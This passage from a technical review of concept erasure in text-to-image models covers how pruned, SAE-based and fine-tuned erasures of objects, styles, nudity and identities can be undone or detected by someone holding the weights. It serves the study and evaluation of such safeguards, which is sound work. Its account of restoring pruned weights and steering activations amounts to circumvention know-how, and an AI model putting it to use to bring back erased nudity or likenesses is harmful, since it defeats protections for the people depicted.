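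Patch embedding replacement, from Cassano and colleagues, might resist inverted latents best. It works much like IRECE but finds the object through SAE features instead of the concept's name, and it discards everything in the marked activations, including what came from the input. Because it chooses the replacement patches at random, the same latent no longer leads to one fixed picture. This resistance depends on whether the features respond to an object that the prompt doesn't name.

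SAEs in the text encoder would give much weaker protection. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (2026), for example, erases identities there. If the starting noise came from inverting a portrait of the person and the prompt were empty, the text encoder's features would contain nothing about that person for the method to change.

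## Recovering a concept with access to weights or activations

An inverted latent or a reference image changes the input to an erased model but not the model. People who have the model's files can also change the model itself by leaving out parts of it, overwriting its weights, adding numbers to its activations while it runs, or training it further.

### Hosted models and released files

A developer can host an image generator on its own computers, where customers send in prompts, perhaps with pictures, and get images back. It can also release the model's weights, as happened with Stable Diffusion 1.x, so that anyone can run the model with whatever program they like.

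SAeUron suits a hosted model, because customers can't change the program that runs the SAE. Someone with the files can leave the SAE out and generate the concept again, since Cywiński and Deja don't alter the base model's weights. The same works for SAEmnesia, SAEParate and patch replacement, but not for PEAK and ConceptACP, which leave no module to remove.

A model file pruned with ConceptPrune does not contain the original values of the pruned weights, so Chavhan and colleagues claim that the removal is permanent.

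Permanently removing a concept does little if the original model is easy to get. Anyone who wants Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5 can download the unpruned version. Pruning can stop people who have the model's weights only if the developer publishes the pruned model and keeps the original private. Experiments on Stable Diffusion are a stand-in for that situation.

### Undoing a pruned model

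In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested the claim that pruning removes a concept permanently. They used only the pruned model, without the original weights, pictures of the concept or further training. A trained weight is almost never exactly zero, so the zeros in the file show which weights ConceptPrune had linked to the concept. The surrounding weights were regular enough for the team to make rough estimates of the deleted values. These estimates had the right sign for over 70% of the deleted weights, compared with about half for guessing. Restoring a model took seven minutes.

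To measure the result, they generated 500 images for each of 12 erased objects and had a classifier label them. The table gives the percentage recognised for some of these objects.

| Object | Unedited | Pruned | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starfish | 100 | 32 | 80 |
| Parachute | 94 | 6 | 71 |
| Church | 86 | 8 | 63 |
| Mountain bike | 97 | 1 | 58 |
| Chain saw | 71 | 0 | 40 |
| Gas pump | 83 | 7 | 31 |
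| French horn | 99 | 2 | 26 |
| Average of all 12 | 92.7 | 8 | 54 |

Accuracy on objects that nobody had tried to erase also rose, from 80% to 91%, close to the unedited model's 93%. The restored weights therefore seem to resemble the lost ones generally, rather than only pushing the model towards churches or parachutes.

This is better evidence of surviving knowledge than a successful inversion, because the tester supplied no picture. The information that brought the parachute back came from the remaining weights and the positions of the zeros. This doesn't show that the pruned model could have drawn a parachute without modification. The no-rebuilding premise concerns a network that lacks the pruned weights, and this test puts approximations of them back.

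Restoration also brought back artistic styles. Across five painters, 82% of the pruned models' images matched their prompts less closely than the original model's did, and restoration reduced this to 51%. Two equally good models that generate different images would score about 50%, so recovery was close to complete on average. It was weaker for Monet, where 76% of images still matched less closely after restoration.

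Nudity came back much less. The paper's main text and appendix give different counts of the images in which a detector found nudity. The counts below are from the appendix, which lists three settings of the restoration method separately.

| Prompts | Unedited | Pruned | Restored, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P (4,703) | 461 | 74 | 50–120 |
| MMA-Diffusion (1,000) | 785 | 57 | 136–173 |
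| Ring-A-Bell (101) | 101 | 22 | 23–53 |

On I2P, one of the three settings resulted in less nudity than pruning alone, and the best recovered only about a quarter of the original count.

Results for objects also varied widely with the setting. Churches appeared in 11% to 62% of images and gas pumps in 1% to 37%. Zhang and colleagues used one setting for all 12 objects rather than tuning it for each, but they knew which concept had been erased and could tell when they had recovered it. They list this knowledge as a limit of their study, along with the tester's need for full access to the weights and the fact that each model had lost only one concept. Nobody has shown what happens when the zeros come from erasing many concepts at once.

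The paper also claims that the method recovers a concept "regardless of how the weights are manipulated", which goes beyond the evidence. The claim rests on an experiment that pruned and then restored the weights that Scissorhands and SalUn mark as critical. After the weights were restored, the classifier recognised the erased objects in 66% and 68% of images, up from 21%. But Scissorhands and SalUn themselves retrain the weights they mark, which leaves no zeros for the method to find. The experiment does show that choosing weights by gradient instead of by Wanda's score wouldn't make pruning any safer.

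### Hiding the zeros

If the zeros give the concept away, the developer can fill the gaps with something less conspicuous. Zhang and colleagues propose Gaussian noise, which leaves the erasure intact as long as it isn't too strong. How well it hides the gaps depends on how much it looks like ordinary weights. These cluster around zero in roughly a bell curve, with a standard deviation $\sigma_U$. Let $\sigma_M$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $\alpha$ the share of weights that the developer replaced. Among all the weights within a distance $w$ of zero, the share that are replacements is

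$$p(w) = \frac{\alpha\,\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{w}{\sqrt2\,\sigma_M}\right)}{\alpha\,\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{w}{\sqrt2\,\sigma_M}\right) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{w}{\sqrt2\,\sigma_U}\right)}$$

The error function, erf, gives the fraction of a bell curve that lies within $w$ of its centre.

Suppose a matrix has a million weights with $\sigma_U = 0.05$, and the developer replaces 1% of them with noise of standard deviation 0.001. About 6,800 of the 10,000 replacements lie within 0.001 of zero, but about 15,800 of the 990,000 untouched weights do too. A weight in this range is therefore a replacement with probability 6,800 / 22,600, or about 0.30.

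That is thirty times the rate for a weight picked at random, but an attacker who flagged every weight in the range would still be wrong more than twice as often as right. Flagging only the smallest values raises the probability to at most 0.34. Weaker noise is much easier to detect. With a standard deviation of 0.0001, a weight within 0.0001 of zero is a replacement with probability 0.81. If the noise had the same spread as the ordinary weights, an attacker could not identify the replacements from their values.

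The probability in the worked case also depends on the share of weights replaced. ConceptPrune removes 1% to 3% of the weights in the matrices it prunes, and at 3% the probability rises from 0.30 to 0.57. P-ESD, the learned pruning method of Yang and colleagues, removes so few weights that the same noise would hide them almost perfectly.

When Zhang and colleagues tried to restore models with this defence, the classifier recognised the erased objects in 6% of images at the weakest noise level and 11% at a stronger one, compared with 54% when the gaps held zeros. Rackets were an exception, recognised in 30% of images at the weakest level.

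These results are hard to connect to the formula because the main text treats the noise levels as variances, while the appendix labels them as standard deviations. The weakest level is $10^{-6}$. If that is a variance, the standard deviation is 0.001, the same as in the worked case. If it is a standard deviation, the replacements would be so small that almost anyone looking for near-zero values would find them, and the attack probably failed only because it looked for exact zeros. A fair test of the defence requires an attacker who knows about it.

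The formula is also applied to each weight separately, but the weights leading out of one hidden unit pass or fail ConceptPrune's second condition together. A group of suspiciously small weights from the same unit could therefore stand out even if no single weight did.

### Finding out what was erased

Noise can't hide anything from someone who has the original model and can subtract one set of weights from the other. They don't need to restore the concept, but may still want to know what the developer removed. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a provider that erases a few people's likenesses to protect their privacy. The public base model may still draw those people, but it doesn't reveal who asked for protection.

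TRACER, a method from Deng and colleagues, takes the original weights, the edited weights and a vocabulary of ordinary words. It doesn't require information about which erasure method the developer used or how many concepts are missing. It looks for the words whose internal representations best account for the changes in the weights, selects them one at a time, and stops when its confidence drops sharply. It generates no images. They report that it identifies the erased concepts in seconds, and far more accurately than comparing the two models' pictures word by word.

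TRACER examines every matrix that has changed, including feed-forward matrices like the ones ConceptPrune prunes. An SAE that acts at run time changes no weights, so TRACER would find no changed matrices. But the files for SAeUron have to list the features to suppress, and the coloured maps that developers use to inspect features would show an outsider what those features represent.

Zhang and colleagues took knowledge of the concept for granted. TRACER could supply it only to someone with the original weights, who would have no need to restore a pruned model. The limit therefore still applies in the case that matters for permanence, when the original weights are unavailable. It may not be strict, though, because the restoration itself uses no information about the concept. A person could restore the model first and then try a range of prompts to see what had changed.

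### Adding directions from the original model

SAE-Audit (Shi and colleagues) also leaves the weights alone and instead changes the activations as the model runs, which requires both the original model and the erased one. Shi and colleagues trained SAEs on the original model's activations and compared how it responded to matched prompts, such as a cat and a dog in the same street. They built a fixed direction from the features whose response to the concept had weakened after erasure, then added it to the erased model's activations. The prompt still named the concept. As a control, they assigned the same values to randomly chosen features.

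They applied this to 13 concepts and six erasure methods. The table gives the percentage of test images in which a detector found the concept, for the three methods discussed in earlier sections. The random control did not exceed 8% for any concept under these three methods.

| Concept | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 74 | 10 | 76 |
| Bicycle | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Truck | 96 | 79 | 62 |
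| Fire hydrant | 69 | 18 | 92 |
| Nudity | 71 | 48 | 59 |
| Van Gogh | 12 | 0 | 15 |
| Monet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seurat | 94 | 55 | 78 |
| Spider-Man | 24 | 4 | 55 |
| Pikachu | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Average of all 13 | 49 | 28 | 47 |

The control scored zero for cats under UCE. Across all six methods, the direction brought back objects and nudity in 26 of the 28 testable combinations of method and concept, and styles, characters and logos in 14 of 39. Eleven other combinations could not be tested, mostly because the erasure had failed so often under ordinary prompts that too few cases were left to recover.

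The much lower average for ESD-u suggests that changing layers beyond the text mapping helps somewhat. But bicycles and trucks came back under ESD-u too, so changing the image-processing layers isn't enough by itself.

These numbers are likely somewhat high because, for each combination, they show the better of two ways of choosing where to add the direction, and the researchers had already seen results on the test scenes when they ran the second. They call the comparison exploratory. When they rebuilt the cat test for UCE and fixed every setting before generating new scenes, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images, compared with none for the random control and 21 for the original model. That doesn't count as recovery under their rule, which requires a margin of 20 percentage points over the control. Human raters recognised the cat more often than the detector did, in 12 of 20 sampled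 images, compared with 2 for the control and 18 for the original model.

### Whether the direction reveals a concept or creates it

The larger difficulty is that the direction comes from a model that can draw cats. When a cat appears, the erased model may have kept its knowledge of cats, or the direction may have supplied it. Shi and colleagues accept both explanations as possible. In one check, they used an early version of the cat direction for an ESD-x model with prompts for dogs. The detector found a cat in 29 of 40 images, compared with 3 for a random direction and 2 with nothing added. With prompts for trucks, cats appeared in 5 of 40. So the direction can add a cat to a picture when the prompt doesn't ask for one, not only reopen a path from the word "cat" to a picture of one.

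In an earlier version of the audit, passing the UCE model's activations through an SAE trained on the original model brought cats back in an extra 16% to 34% of images, even with no direction added. The SAE had learned to rebuild activations as the original model would have produced them, and it seems to have partly undone the edit. A developer combining UCE with an SAE for extra safety would have to check for this.

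However, the direction holds very little detail. It is the same vector at every position and every step, so it can't specify where the ears go or how the legs meet the body. The erased model has to supply those details, much as it does with a learned embedding. In 10 of 20 images, raters saw a recognisable cat in the scene the prompt described. Much of the cat's shape in those images must have come from the erased model's weights. This is unsurprising for UCE, which leaves every feed-forward weight unchanged.

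The failures suggest that much of the result may come from the direction alone. Some images contained cat fur but no cat. In the bicycle tests, repeated frames often filled the picture and the person in the prompt disappeared, yet the detector still counted a bicycle. A useful control, like the untrained network in *TINA+*, would be to add the cat direction to a generator trained without any cats. If that model also produced cats, the test would be weak evidence of what an erasure had left behind.

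A score of zero is also hard to interpret. Monet's style never appeared with the sparse directions, but Shi and colleagues brought it back in 88% of images under ESD-u by using a plain direction, the average difference between the activations for the two kinds of prompt, computed without an SAE. Those images tended to show the brushwork without the composition. Thirty selected features may be a poor description of a style that covers the whole canvas. The detector also recognised Monet in only 47% of the original model's images, so there was less to recover.

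None of the six erasure methods prunes weights or uses an SAE, but one comparison in the audit bears on SAeUron. When Shi and colleagues chose features by SAeUron's score instead of their own, at the same strength, the number of cats rose from 8 to 21 out of 48. The features that SAeUron would suppress are evidently good at producing the object. This supports the method's choice of features but doesn't show that suppressing them would be enough to keep the object out.

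The audit would be most informative for ConceptPrune. If adding a cat direction after the early layers led a pruned model to draw well-formed cats in the right scene, that would show that the remaining weights can build a cat without the pruned ones. With SAeUron, the outcome would depend on where the direction was added. A direction added before the SAE would raise the features that the SAE suppresses, so the suppression should remove much of it. The SAE would not suppress a direction added after it. But a tester who can write to the activations can also leave the SAE out, so for SAeUron the audit could only be used to study the generator, not to simulate a realistic threat.

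### Light fine-tuning

People often fine-tune released weights, training a model a little further on their own pictures so that it draws a particular person, product or style. Someone can do this to bring back an erased concept. Fine-tuning for another purpose may also bring the concept back by accident, and Deng and colleagues cite earlier work in which this happened.

Shi and colleagues include a deliberate version among their comparisons. They fine-tuned each erased model for 200 steps, with the original model as a guide, and counted how often the concept then appeared:

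| Erased model | After fine-tuning | With the sparse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, ESD-x | 89% | 53% |
| Cat, UCE | 61% | 76% |
| Nudity, ESD-x | 76% | 41% |
| Nudity, ESD-u | 76% | 8% |
| Van Gogh, ESD-x | 100% | 0% |

The second column uses only one of the two ways of placing the direction, so some of its values are lower than the best results given above. Fine-tuning recovered the two concepts on which the direction had nearly or completely failed. But the original model again supplied information about the concept, and 200 steps of guided training can teach a network something new as well as restore what it had kept. If the erased model relearned the concept in far fewer steps than a model that never had it, the erased model must have kept something useful.

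These results are for ESD and UCE, so applying them to pruning is an inference. A pruned weight is stored as a zero, and training will change it unless the trainer holds it at zero. Zhang and colleagues recovered much of the erased concept with rough estimates and no training, so a pruned model would probably relearn an object quickly from a few pictures of it. Someone who fine-tunes the model on churches might undo an erasure of churches without knowing the concept had been erased.

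With SAeUron, fine-tuning matters mainly for hosted services that let customers train their own versions. The developer can keep the SAE in place, but fine-tuning changes the generator, and the SAE learned its features from the old one. In the audit, SAEs trained on the original model explained an average of 51% of the variance in its activations and 45% in those of the erased models. The largest gap for a single block was 22 percentage points. The erasure edits were meant to change the model as little as possible, but a customer's fine-tuning may change it much more. A church could then show up in features that the developer never chose to suppress, or in the part of the activation that SAeUron leaves unchanged. The developer would need to test the erasure again on each customer's version.
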